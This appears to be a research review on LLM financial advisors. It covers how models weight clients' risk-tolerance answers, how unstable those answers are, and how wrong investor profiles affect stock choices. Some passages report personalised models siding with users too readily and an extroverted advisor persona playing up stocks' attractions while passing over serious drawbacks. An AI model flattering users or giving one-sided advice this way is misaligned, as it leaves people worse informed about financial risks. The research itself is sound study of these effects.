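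Ticking a box is no better evidence of what shaped a recommendation than an LLM's explanation is, but the participants' recommendations did vary with several traits. They recommended more risk for investors with higher incomes, more wealth or less debt, and less risk for those who were older, more risk-averse or new to the stock market. This pattern broadly agrees with portfolio theory.

Bakshi and the same three colleagues later compared human advisors with an LLM in *From Humans to Algorithms* (2026). They report that the LLM's advice was about three times as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as the human advisors' advice, both professional and lay.

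The human advisors may react too weakly, so the LLM's reaction, though three times as strong, isn't necessarily three times too strong. In the 2015 experiment, advisors who took more risk with their own money also recommended more risk to others. Rumpf and colleagues also cite a 2017 study of Canadian clients by Foerster and colleagues, in which the identity of the advisor explained one and a half times as much of the variation in portfolios as all the client characteristics together. A portfolio recommended by a human advisor may therefore reflect the advisor's tastes more than the client's.

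*One Advisor for the Whole World?* found that the advice a household received depended on which LLM it consulted. Advice can also depend on things that should be irrelevant. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and found that the recommended stock share differed between men and women. Two-thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts, and the other third came from gender labels attached to otherwise identical prompts.

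In the same study, GPT-5.2 did recommend a smaller share of stocks to older people, as theory would suggest, so it didn't follow just one answer. But according to MIT Sloan, its advice adjusted less well to shocks such as unemployment, which can sharply reduce a person's capacity for risk without changing their tolerance for it.

### When the answer should decide

Bakshi and colleagues point out that it is up to clients to say how much risk they are willing to take. An advisor that adjusts a client's answer based on age or income may be overriding a real preference. Whether this is a good enough reason to follow the client's answer depends on whether the client chose the low or high end of the risk scale.

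In October 2026, Bakshi and colleagues described each of 100 real American households to seven current models eleven times, changing only the answer to the 0–10 risk question. When the answer was 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the households, regardless of age or wealth. Holding no stocks for several decades may cost the cautious young saver a lot of money. But if she understands that and still doesn't want stocks, advising her to buy them would ignore her preference.

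At the other end of the scale, a client's capacity for risk has to set the limit, and the current models do consider age as well as the answer on the scale. When the answer was 10, they recommended an average of 85% in stocks to clients under 40 and 55% to those aged 60 or over. Wealth made little difference to the effect of the answer. Each extra point on the scale raised the recommended share of stocks by 6.4 to 6.9 percentage points, whether the household was in the poorest, middle or richest third.

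A limit based on age is only a partial substitute for assessing capacity. If the man of 61 followed the average advice for his age group and held 55% in stocks, a 40% fall in stocks would lose him 22% of his savings, instead of the 36% he would lose with 90% in stocks. The remaining $62,400 would last him a little over three years, so he would still run out of money more than ten months before his pension starts. His capacity is limited because he needs all of the money within four years, unlike many people his age.

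## How much advice changes when the same person answers again

Many people answer questions about their risk tolerance differently when asked again, so an advisor can record a client's answer exactly and still have a poor measure of that tolerance. This is a particular problem for advisors that rely heavily on that one answer, as LLMs tend to.

### How often people change their answer

In 2009, the Federal Reserve re-interviewed households from its 2007 survey and repeated its question about risk, which had four possible answers ranging from no risk to substantial risk. Among the 2,859 households eligible for the audit by Bakshi and colleagues, 41% chose a different answer the second time. The correlation between the two sets of answers, a measure of retest reliability, was 0.47, where 1 would mean the first answers perfectly predicted the second and 0 would mean they didn't help. A score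 of 0.8 counts as evidence that a measure is reliable, according to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, but the usual gap between the two tests is only one or two weeks.

People also change their answers within months, with no financial crisis in between. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, and retested some of them six months later. Bakshi and colleagues used the study's public data to compare the answers of 171 people who had twice rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10. About a third changed their rating by two points or more, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.57.

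A different answer can mean that the person's attitude has changed or that at least one of the answers was inaccurate. For instance, someone who hesitates between "average" and "above-average" risk may pick one this year and the other next year without changing their mind. Advice should change in response to a real change in attitude, but not an inaccurate answer.

Several studies suggest that much of the instability is measurement error. In Frey and colleagues' own analysis of their retest, which covered 109 people, self-ratings of various kinds had an average correlation of 0.68 between the two tests. The correlation was 0.85 for a general factor, which summarises what the 39 measures have in common. Combining measures averages out some of the error, but the combined score could not be this stable unless the underlying attitude was fairly stable too.

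Comparing shorter and longer gaps between answers also helps to separate error from real change. If attitudes drifted steadily, the correlation between two answers would keep falling as the gap grew. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, found a correlation of about 0.5 for self-ratings five years apart, and little further decline over ten years. Bagaïni and colleagues, who had much more data, found that correlations do fall substantially over longer gaps, so some of the change is probably real. But their reliability estimate of 0.61 for self-ratings excludes this drift, so even two ratings made at almost the same moment would correlate at only about 0.61.

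Answers about gambles are even less stable. *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?* (Sahm, 2007) used a survey that asked Americans aged 45 to 70 to choose between two hypothetical jobs. One guaranteed their current income for life, while the other had an even chance of doubling it or cutting it by a third. Follow-up questions made the cut larger or smaller. Nearly half of the people who answered more than once changed risk tolerance category. Across 6,622 pairs of answers, the rank correlation was only 0.18, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means both sets of answers rank people in the same order.

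Sahm nevertheless found only modest systematic changes in risk tolerance, which fell a little with age and rose when the economy improved. Losing a job or developing a serious illness had little measurable effect. However, her statistical model counts every change that the recorded facts can't explain as error, including real changes of mind whose reasons the survey didn't record.

Longer questionnaires give steadier results. *A longitudinal study of financial risk tolerance* (Van de Venter, Michayluk and Davey, 2012) found that people's scores changed relatively little from year to year over five years. *Does financial risk tolerance change over time?* (Kuzniak and Grable, 2017) also found attitudes generally stable, although some groups shifted significantly. *A longitudinal perspective on financial risk tolerance* (Roszkowski and Cordell, 2009) reported a lower stability figure, about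 0.56 after roughly a year, but from only 36 students.

*A Comparison of Financial Risk-Tolerance Assessment Methods in Predicting Subsequent Risk Tolerance* (2024) compared the Federal Reserve's single question with a 13-item questionnaire. Its 365 participants answered both in October 2020 and again in March 2021. The questionnaire better predicted their later attitudes and portfolio choices, though the single question was still useful. The average questionnaire score rose only from 24.00 to 24.17 on a scale from 13 to 47. A stable average doesn't show that individuals answered consistently, because rises and falls in their scores can cancel out.

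### The same households with two different answers

Bakshi and colleagues tested how much this instability affects advice. In October 2026, they described 800 of the American households to seven current models from five companies, once with the household's 2007 risk answer and once with its 2009 answer. Everything else in the description kept its 2007 value. One prompt described a 46-year-old with a high school diploma, a household income of $43,000, a net worth of $219,000 and $37,000 in financial assets, who was willing to take average risks for average returns. The model had to reply with only the percentage of the financial assets to hold in stocks.

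The swing, which is the average change in this percentage between the same household's two answers, was 10 to 16 points, depending on the model. This average includes the households that gave the same answer both times. They made up more than half of the total, and their two prompts were identical. Among households whose answer changed, the swing was 24 to 35 points. For the 46-year-old, a swing of 30 points would move $11,100 into or out of stocks.

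LLMs can also give different replies to the same prompt, so Bakshi and colleagues repeated some prompts unchanged. The recommendation then moved by 0.6 to 4.2 points on average, far too little to account for the swing.

The difference between a household's two recommendations was also large compared with how much the models tailored their advice to different people. It was 43% to 52% of the researchers' measure of how widely recommendations varied between households, which differed in age and wealth.

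The Basel and Berlin ratings gave similar results, with swings of 11 to 18 points. Besides the rating, these profiles gave only a country, an age band, a level of education and savings of 20,000 in the local currency. A model has little else to base its advice on, so these swings are easier to excuse than those for the American households.

### Whose advice changes most

The advice changed about twice as much for clients under 40 as for those aged 60 or over. The table gives averages over the seven models for the 800 American households.

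| Group in 2007 | Households that changed their answer | Average swing, all households | Average swing if the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| 40 to 59 | 44% | 13.6 | 29.1 |
| 60 and over | 31% | 10.0 | 29.2 |
| Poorest third by net worth | 43% | 17.1 | 37.4 |
| Middle third | 45% | 14.5 | 30.3 |
| Richest third | 36% | 11.2 | 27.7 |

Younger clients changed their answers more often, and the models' advice shifted more when they did. The frequency of the changes had the larger effect. If clients under 40 had changed their answers only as often as the oldest group, their advice would have swung by about 14 points on average instead of 20.4.

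The recommendations react more strongly to younger clients' answers because the models limit older clients' stock share, which leaves less room for the answer to change it. When Bakshi and colleagues varied only the 0–10 answer, each extra point raised the recommended share by 8.4 percentage points for clients under 40 and 5.2 for those aged 60 or over. It can be reasonable to recommend more stocks to young clients and give their attitude more weight, but errors in their answers then change the advice more.

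The difference by wealth is harder to interpret. Wealth made little difference in that test, so most of the gap seems to come from two other differences between the groups. The poorest third is younger, with a median age of 40 against 55 for the richest third. Also, 62% of its changes of answer involved the most cautious level, against 39% for the richest third. Clients at that level get almost no stocks, so moving into or out of it changes the advice a lot.

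A regression gave similar results. With no controls, a household with ten times the net worth had a swing 2.2 points smaller. When Bakshi and colleagues controlled for age, income and education, the difference shrank to 0.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The swing still fell by 2.5 points with each decade of age. The audit left out households with less than $5,000 in financial assets, so it can't show whether advice is less stable for the poorest.

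### How far the advice should move

Some swing is justified, because even an unreliable answer contains information. A method from educational testing gives one estimate of how much. A pupil who gets an unusually high mark has probably had some luck as well as ability, so the best estimate of their ability lies between the mark and the class average. Truman Kelley's formula, from 1927, puts it as follows:

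Estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

With a reliability of 1, the estimate equals the score, and with a reliability of 0, it equals the average.

An investment advisor knows more than the average, because age, income, wealth and education also help to predict how a client will answer. Bakshi and colleagues therefore replaced the average with the answer that these facts predict, and the reliability with a smaller weight:

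Weight = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the facts predict. The formula assumes that an answer is the sum of a true attitude and random error. If attitudes stay the same between the two surveys, the retest correlation of 0.47 means that 47% of the variation in answers reflects attitude and 53% is error.

Facts about a client, such as age and income, predict 21% of the variation in answers. Random error is unrelated to these facts, so all of this 21% reflects attitude. Attitude accounts for 47% of the variation in total, so the remaining 79% consists of 26 percentage points of attitude and 53 of error. The weight is therefore 0.26/0.79, or 0.33. When a client's answer differs from what the facts predict, about a third of the difference is likely to reflect attitude.

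Suppose the four risk levels are numbered 1 to 4, and a client's circumstances predict an answer of 1.8. She chooses level 3, above-average risk, so her estimated attitude is 1.8 + 0.33 × (3 − 1.8), or about 2.2. Two years later she chooses level 2, and the estimate becomes 1.8 + 0.33 × (2 − 1.8), or about 1.87. The estimate has fallen by only a third as much as her answer. If the advisor recommends 30 percentage points more in stocks for each level, using her answers directly would cut her stock share by 30 points, while using the estimates would cut it by about 10.

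Economists have long made corrections of this kind. In *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses*, Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro (2008) estimated respondents' risk tolerance numerically from their answers to the job gambles and showed how to allow for measurement error.

The formula gives good estimates on average, but it can be badly wrong about a particular client. If the circumstances of the 61-year-old trader predict an answer of 1.7 and he chooses 4, his estimate is about 2.5, even though he really has been bold for decades. For the young saver who wants no risk at all, the estimate would be higher than her answer, so the advice would include more stocks than she asked for. The audit by Bakshi and colleagues also tested ways to get better information from the client, including a clarifying question.

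### How the models compare with this benchmark

Applying the benchmark to a model requires knowing how far the model would move its advice if the client's attitude had really changed. Bakshi and colleagues first used each model's response to the ordinary answers for this. The swings came out about three times too large, but that result was almost guaranteed because the benchmark was a third of the model's own response.

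They then asked the models about the first 200 households again, with an added line saying that answers to the question are very reliable and that almost everyone chooses the same statement a couple of years later. A model that normally discounts the answer should respond to it more strongly after reading this line. Five of the seven models hardly changed their response, which was already 96% to 100% as strong without the line as with it. The figure was 89% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It would have been 33% for a model that, without the line, discounted the answer as the formula recommends.

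A better benchmark is therefore a third of the model's response to an answer it has been told to trust. For these 200 households, the benchmark swing was about 5 points, while the actual swings ranged from 11.2 to 18.1. Depending on the model, the advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as the benchmark.

The calculation depends heavily on the reliability of 0.47, so Bakshi and colleagues repeated it with higher values. Each figure in the last four columns is the actual swing divided by the benchmark swing, so 1 would mean the model changed its advice by the right amount.

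| Model | Swing in points | Reliability 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 11.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 16.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 18.1 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

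### Real changes and doubtful assumptions

The 0.47 figure is probably too low, because the two surveys took place on either side of the 2008 crash, which may have changed some people's attitudes. *Which U.S. Households Changed Risk Tolerance During the Great Recession?* (Kim, 2014), which made a separate count from the same panel, found that 28% of households lowered their answer and 16% raised it. Random error alone should produce about as many rises as falls, so the surplus of falls suggests a real move towards caution. *Do Market Returns Influence Risk Tolerance?* (Yao and Curl, 2011) also found that risk tolerance tends to rise and fall with the stock market.

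A general move towards caution doesn't by itself lower the retest correlation, though. Mata and colleagues explain that the correlation measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another, which they can do even as they become more cautious on average. The crisis made the answer look less reliable only to the extent that it affected people differently, for example if those who lost a job or a house became more cautious than their neighbours. Advice should follow such changes, but the benchmark counts them as error.

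The six-month retest did not span the crisis. Its correlation was 0.57, and the average for self-ratings in the same study was 0.68. If the true reliability lies between these values, error accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in how answers changed between 2007 and 2009, and real changes account for the rest. The models' swings would then be 1.4 to 2.4 times the benchmark. Bagaïni and colleagues' reliability estimate of 0.61 is near the middle of the range from 0.57 to 0.68. At a reliability of 0.6, the swings would be 1.6 to 2.2 times the benchmark, which seems a fairer summary than the headline figure of 2.4 to 3.3.

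At a reliability of 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 no longer clearly exceeds the benchmark (ratio 1.08, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.20), while the other six models still exceed it by 35% to 46%. But Bakshi and colleagues know of no retest in which a single question about risk was that reliable.

The benchmark also assumes the four levels are equally spaced and that advice changes in proportion to the answer. The step from no risk to average risk may be much larger than the next one. When Bakshi and colleagues instead treated the levels as rough divisions of a continuous scale, the reliability rose to 0.56, the weight rose to 0.40, and the ratios fell to between 2.0 and 2.7.

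Another assumption is that errors are unrelated to the client's circumstances. Sahm allowed for larger errors among some groups, such as people with less education. If errors do vary in size this way, applying a weight of 0.33 to every client relies too much on some clients' answers and too little on others'.

The hardest assumption to check concerns the line about reliable answers. A model might have ignored the line and kept discounting the answer, in which case the benchmark would discount it twice and exaggerate the excess. Or a model might have read the line as a request to follow the answer more closely than it normally would, even for a real change in attitude, and the excess would then be larger than the table shows. The models did react to the opposite line, which warned that the answers are unreliable, so they don't ignore such statements altogether, but this doesn't show how they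 would respond to a client's true attitude.

None of these doubts changes the finding that recommendations for the same household differed by 24 to 35 points on average when its answer changed. However, each recommendation was a reply to a single prompt that asked for a number. In a longer conversation, an advisor might notice a contradiction or give even more weight to the client's latest statement.

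Bakshi and colleagues also didn't measure whether the recommendations caused harm. They don't claim to know the right stock share for any household, and two recommendations 15 percentage points apart may both be suitable. Nor did they observe whether anyone would follow the advice. A client who ignores a poor recommendation loses nothing, but one who sells when the advice changes and buys back when it changes again could lose money on both trades.

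## What a wrong profile does to the user's decisions

In the second stage of the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, participants discussed the four stocks with the advisor, then ranked them by how much they would like to invest in each.

Conversations about each stock averaged 18 turns. The advisor's instructions included each company's share prices for 2023, a summary of its business and material from its latest earnings call. Participants were still playing their assigned investor, so they had to choose stocks that suited that investor rather than themselves.

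A financial expert set the correct order by scoring each stock from 0 to 3, one point for each of the investor's three preferences it met. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each participant's order and the expert's. In the table, elicitation counts as successful if the profile captured at least two of the three preferences. A separate group of participants used the extroverted and conscientious versions.

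| Advisor in the second stage | All sessions | Elicitation succeeded | Elicitation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the profile | 0.110 | – | – |
| With the profile | 0.310 | 0.481 | −0.228 |
| With the profile, extroverted | 0.122 | 0.243 | −0.286 |
| With the profile, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.365 | −0.025 |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that personalised advice helps when the profile is accurate, but that the advisor steers people towards the wrong stocks when elicitation fails.

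### What the correlations mean for four stocks

With four stocks, the rank correlation is:

Rank correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10

Suppose the expert ranks four companies for the conservative income seeker in this order: an electricity company, a food manufacturer, a carmaker and a biotechnology firm. If a participant swaps the first two, the ranks differ from the expert's by 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the correlation is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. If another participant moves the food manufacturer to last place and keeps the others in order, the ranks differ by 0, 2, 1 and 1, and the correlation is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, a little below the average after successful elicitation.

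The closest possible correlation to −0.228 is −0.2, and only two of the 24 possible orders produce it. One puts the biotechnology firm first, followed by the other three in the correct order. The other puts the electricity company last, after the other three in the correct order. A participant who bought only their first choice would own the worst of the four stocks under the first order and the second-best under the second, so the same correlation can mean very different amounts of harm.

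Someone choosing at random would score 0 on average. The participants without personalised advice averaged only 0.110, even though they had read the investor's narrative, so the task was evidently hard.

### Whether the profile was to blame

A wrong profile could easily cause a bad decision. If the income seeker's profile lists fast growth as the goal, the advisor will present the biotechnology firm as a good match. But the evidence that this happened is weaker than the negative correlation suggests, partly because it comes from very few sessions.

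Takayanagi and colleagues don't state how many sessions failed, but the averages for the plain personalised advisor allow an estimate. If f is the share of sessions that failed, then:

0.481 × (1 − f) − 0.228 × f = 0.310

This gives f = 0.171/0.709, or 24%, which is 7 of the 29 participants. The average questionnaire ratings from successful sessions are all consistent with a group of 21 people, which would leave 8 rather than 7.

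With only seven rankings, chance has a large effect on the average. The score of a random ranking of four stocks has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the average of seven has a standard error of 0.58/√7, or 0.22. Seven random rankings would average −0.228 or lower about 15% of the time. The other two versions of the advisor don't show whether the result is due to chance, since one has a similar negative average and the other's is almost exactly zero.

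The researchers' significance tests also don't show that failed elicitation is worse than no personalisation. Participants ranked the stocks significantly better after successful elicitation than after failed elicitation or without personalisation. The table marks improvements over the unpersonalised advisor but includes no test for harm relative to it. If the rankings varied about as much as random ones, the difference between −0.228 and 0.110 has a standard error of about 0.24, so it could be due to chance.

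Even the benefit of an accurate profile is uncertain. The 0.481 figure for personalised sessions leaves out the failed ones, while the 0.110 figure for unpersonalised sessions includes them all. It is fairer to compare all sessions in both groups, which gives 0.310 against 0.110, and the researchers don't mark that improvement as significant.

Participants were also not randomly assigned to correct or wrong profiles, a problem that more data would not solve. A participant who confuses growth stocks with value stocks may give the advisor wrong answers in the first stage and then misjudge the stocks in the second, whatever the advisor does. The participant's confusion would then cause both the wrong profile and the bad ranking.

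The assigned investor could also explain part of the difference. Elicitation failed far more often with the risk-taking value investor than with the other two, so most failed sessions probably involved that role. If that investor's four stocks were also harder to rank, failed sessions would have lower correlations even if the profile had no effect.

The existing data may be enough to check both explanations. Participants who used the unpersonalised advisor also went through elicitation, but the advisor didn't receive their profiles. If the participants in this group whose elicitation failed also ranked the stocks badly, the profile can't have been the reason. Takayanagi and colleagues report only the group's overall average.

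### How to test the effect directly

An experiment could settle the question by randomly giving the advisor a correct profile, a wrong one or none, regardless of what the elicitation conversation produced. The correct profile would come from the investor's narrative, and the wrong one would be the same profile with some entries reversed. Confused participants would be about equally common in every group, so a clear difference between the groups' rankings would have to come from the profile. Randomizing separately for each of the three investor roles would also keep the roles balanced across the groups.

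A fourth group should get a profile with blank entries, because a failed session can produce blank entries, wrong entries or both, and the blank ones probably do less harm.

If rankings vary as much as random ones, such an experiment would need only about 46 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between −0.228 and 0.110. Participants who play a role don't risk their own money, so researchers could safely give them bad advice as long as they explained it afterwards.

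### When a generic answer is better

*PrefDisco* ran a related test on explanations rather than investments, to see whether a model that questions the user and then tailors its answer does better than one that answers immediately. It used 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from 2024 and 2025 and all since superseded. They answered problems in ten areas, including mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, for simulated users who might want, for example, less jargon or more reassurance. Each area had 1,000 pairs of a user and a problem. The models could take up to five turns, and the users answered truthfully but volunteered nothing.

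As in the experiments with CAPE, the scale runs from 0 for a generic answer to 100 for one written with the user's full profile. Testing 21 models in ten areas gave 210 average scores, and 61 of them (29%) were below 0, meaning that asking and then personalising made the answers worse on average. Each score averages many conversations, so 29% is not the share of conversations that ended badly. Sixteen of the 61 scores were within five points of 0, but others were much lower, such as the −50 for OpenAI's o3 on logic problems. The highest of the 210 scores was 40, so no model achieved half of the possible improvement in any area.

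The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to produce better-fitting answers. However, when the researchers made the models ask exactly two, four or eight questions, additional questions improved the fit in social reasoning but reduced it in mathematics and science. Apparently, a model can handle the extra information so badly that its answers fit worse than they would have without it.

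Personalisation also made the answers less accurate. The models solved 65.2% of the problems when they answered immediately, 61.8% when they had the user's full profile, and 60.1% when they had to ask about the user's preferences. About two-thirds of the loss occurred even when the profile was complete and correct. The researchers suggest that training on mathematical problems makes models rely on a few solution methods, so they make mistakes when a user's preferences require a different one.

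Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three other costs of personalisation in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They gave 13 models a user's profile, excerpts from the user's past conversations, or both, and compared the responses with the same models' responses without this information. The personalised responses brought up irrelevant personal details, offered a narrower range of options, and sided with the user too readily, for example in disputes where the user was clearly at fault. The average deterioration was 45.9% for irrelevant details, 41.7% for narrower options and 61.7% for excessive agreement.

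The narrowing of options matters most for an advisor. Wang and colleagues measured this by combining 50 user profiles with 100 open-ended requests for advice. For each request, they collected every option that appeared in any response and marked those useful to each user. They then sampled each personalised response 20 times to see which useful options were repeatedly missing.

These profiles were accurate, so the experiment doesn't show what a wrong one would do. A wrong profile would presumably narrow the user's choice to the wrong options, which could also make the error harder to discover. If the young saver's profile lists "no risk" only because nobody has explained stock funds to her, an advisor that follows it may never mention one, and she would then have no chance to say she might be interested.

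### What it could cost in money

Choukhmane and colleagues estimated the effects of poorly informed advice in dollars, although they didn't test wrong profiles. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an LLM, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. The 952 usable descriptions averaged 43 words, and the two requests averaged 27 words each. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey's summary of the research for MIT Sloan, includes a typical request, in which the user asks only where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterwards.

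The researchers then simulated the lives of 1,000 people from the age of 22. Each simulated year has the same steps:

1. The simulation picks the messages of a survey respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in them with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answers the three messages together in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model converts this advice into amounts to spend and to put into safe savings, stock funds, individual stocks and other risky assets.
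4. The simulated person follows the advice exactly, and random draws determine next year's job, pay and investment returns.

The simulated person could not reply, so GPT-5.2 could not have learned anything more by asking questions. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Choukhmane and colleagues list the use of single messages instead of conversations as a limitation. The study therefore shows what happens when an advisor relies only on what the user happens to mention.

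To compare groups, the researchers ran the simulation separately on each group's messages, using the same random draws. Messages from people with lower financial literacy led to $46,000 less wealth at age 60, a difference of 4.1%. The dollar figure is imprecise. In the March version it was $45,878 with a standard error of $26,282, so the 95% interval runs from about $6,000 more wealth to $97,000 less. The percentage is more precise, with an interval of 1.3% to 7.0%.

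*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), an article from Stanford's business school, says the gap arose because people with low financial literacy gave less information about their situation and so got less personalised advice. The figures in the March version give this explanation little support. The simulation's lower-literacy group was the 598 of 952 respondents who got at least one of five test questions wrong. They described their finances in 43.2 words on average, compared with 42.6 for people with a perfect score, and 64% of them included a number, compared with 67%. Those who got three or fewer questions right did write shorter messages, especially about investing, but they made up less than half of the group.

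The topics and vocabulary of the messages may matter more than their length. People with high financial literacy used more investment terms, and the replies they received discussed investments more. GPT-5.2 advised the lower-literacy group to put an average of 1.6 percentage points less in stocks. That difference accounts for the wealth gap, since the model advised the same group to save slightly more. If someone's vocabulary affects the advice, an advisor could reduce the effect by asking directly about risk and goals, though the simulation didn't test that.

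Another comparison better fits the idea that saying less leads to worse advice. People who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice wrote about 90 words in total, compared with 104 for those who had. Following the advice they received led to $100,000 less wealth at age 60 than following the other group's, mainly because GPT-5.2 told them to save less. But the two groups may also have asked about different things, so message length isn't necessarily the reason.

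Another test suggests that collecting more facts would not be enough to improve the advice without guidance on how to use them. Choukhmane and colleagues added the simulated person's age, income, savings and other financial details to the ordinary messages and asked for exact amounts. The recommendations hardly changed. After a job loss that cut income by about half, the model still recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage, even for people with plenty of savings. It recommended a smaller cut when the researchers wrote a prompt that contained the same kinds of facts but also set out economic assumptions and told the model to act as an advisor trained in lifetime financial planning.

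The simulation is probably a poor guide to the harm from a wrong profile that an advisor keeps for years. It picks new messages every year, so the same simulated person can write as a nervous saver at 40 and a cryptocurrency enthusiast at 41. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out over a lifetime, whereas a saved profile would repeat the same error every year.

Under the March version's assumptions, safe savings earn 2% a year after inflation and stocks earn 6.4 percentage points more on average. Suppose a client would choose to hold 60% in stocks if she understood the options, but a wrong profile keeps her at 30%. Ignoring tax, her average return falls from 5.84% to 3.92% a year. If the error lasts 30 years, a single deposit of $10,000 would grow to about $31,700 on average instead of $54,900.

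Average wealth is a poor measure of harm, though, because it counts only errors that make the advice too cautious. If a profile wrongly recorded a cautious client as bold, she would hold more stocks and end up richer on average, but with a greater chance of a loss she can't bear. The same is true of the 61-year-old trader with 90% in stocks. The $46,000 gap is also not entirely a loss if some people in the lower-literacy group would have chosen less risk anyway. The simulation did not measure how much risk they wanted.

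## Whether users notice that the advice does not fit them

A client can catch a wrong profile without seeing it, because the advice may look wrong. Someone who asked for regular income can object when the advisor recommends a young biotechnology firm, but only if they read the advice closely and know that such firms seldom pay dividends.

Takayanagi and colleagues collected some evidence on whether users can tell if advice fits them. After ranking the stocks, participants rated the advisor on seven statements, each from 1 to 7. One group rated versions of the advisor with and without a profile. Another group rated the conscientious and extroverted versions, which both had profiles.

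| Statement about the advisor | Without profile | With profile | Conscientious | Extroverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands my needs | 5.76 | 5.72 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| I feel content relying on it | 5.10 | 5.24 | 5.04 | 5.15 |
| Knows the stock well | 5.69 | 5.69 | 5.96 | 6.08 |
| I am willing to use it | 5.31 | 5.48 | 4.89 | 5.46 |
| Gave good suggestions | 5.24 | 5.52 | 5.42 | 5.54 |
| I am satisfied overall | 5.35 | 5.69 | 5.27 | 5.58 |
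| Provides the financial knowledge needed | 5.52 | 5.97 | 5.69 | 5.65 |

The advisors with and without a profile differed significantly only on the last statement, about the information they provided (5.97 against 5.52). Participants thought the advisor without a profile understood their needs just as well as the one with a profile.

The ratings don't quite establish Takayanagi and colleagues' conclusion that inexperienced users can't judge the advice and so won't catch the LLM's mistakes. With only 29 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, such as the one in overall satisfaction (p = 0.12). Participants may also have had little to notice, since it is uncertain whether the profile improved people's rankings. The one significant difference could be chance, because seven independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive 30% of the time.

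The most relevant ratings come from the sessions in which elicitation failed. Takayanagi and colleagues don't report these, but subtracting the successful sessions from the total leaves eight participants. They rated the personalised advisor 5.25 on average for understanding their needs, compared with 5.90 among the 21 whose elicitation succeeded. Their average satisfaction was 5.4, compared with 5.8. They may have sensed that something was wrong, but they weren't very concerned, and they were slightly more satisfied than they had been with the unpersonalised advisor (5.1). Eight people are too few to make much of these differences, but they rated an advisor working from a mostly wrong profile well above the midpoint of the scale.

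### The advisor people preferred

Participants were more willing to use the extroverted advisor than the conscientious one (5.46 against 4.89). This result is more solid, since its p-value of 0.005 remains significant after correcting for seven tests. Yet participants' stock rankings were closer to chance after they talked to the extroverted advisor. Their average correlation with the expert's ranking was 0.12, against 0.26 for the conscientious advisor.

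Takayanagi and colleagues say the extroverted advisor gave worse advice, but they report no test of the difference between these two correlations. If the rankings varied about as much as random ones, a difference of 0.14 between two sets of about 30 is roughly one standard error, so it could easily be chance. They also say in the abstract that users were more satisfied with the extroverted advisor and had more emotional trust in it. The difference in satisfaction was not significant, and the difference in emotional trust was significant only among participants whose elicitation had succeeded with both advisors, apparently 17 people.

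The two advisors' language did differ clearly. The extroverted advisor used more positive words and the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words, based on counts that used a dictionary of financial vocabulary and were adjusted for sentence length. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that the extroverted advisor emphasized a stock's attractions and passed over serious drawbacks. The conscientious advisor was more balanced, but some participants found it less confident. An investor who dislikes large losses needs to hear about the drawbacks, so a pleasant conversation could leave them worse informed.

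The instructions changed five personality traits at once, so extroversion may not be the reason for these differences. For example, the conscientious advisor was high in neuroticism and low in agreeableness, which could explain both its gloomier language and people's reluctance to use it.

Presentation can affect how people judge financial advice even when the recommendation stays the same. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) had 285 American adults evaluate advice on eight fictional financial decisions. They wrote three versions of each recommendation, in the styles of an AI assistant, a financial planner and an online community, and kept the facts and main reasoning the same. The style affected people's opinions of the message and their worries about its safety. When participants ranked all three versions, they preferred the planner's style even without a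 label naming the source.

### Advice that sounds personal

People notice when an advisor mentions their circumstances. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 Americans with investing experience ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The researchers assigned GPT-5.4 one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of who the participant was. For half the participants, GPT-5.4 also had to connect every argument to a fact about their life, such as their job, income or household.

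These participants gave an average of 5.57 out of 7 when asked whether the recommendations seemed tailored to them and drew on information about them, while the other half gave 3.39. But the researchers had fixed the recommendation in advance, regardless of the participant, and personalized only the arguments. An advisor that only mentions a client's situation can therefore seem to have considered it.

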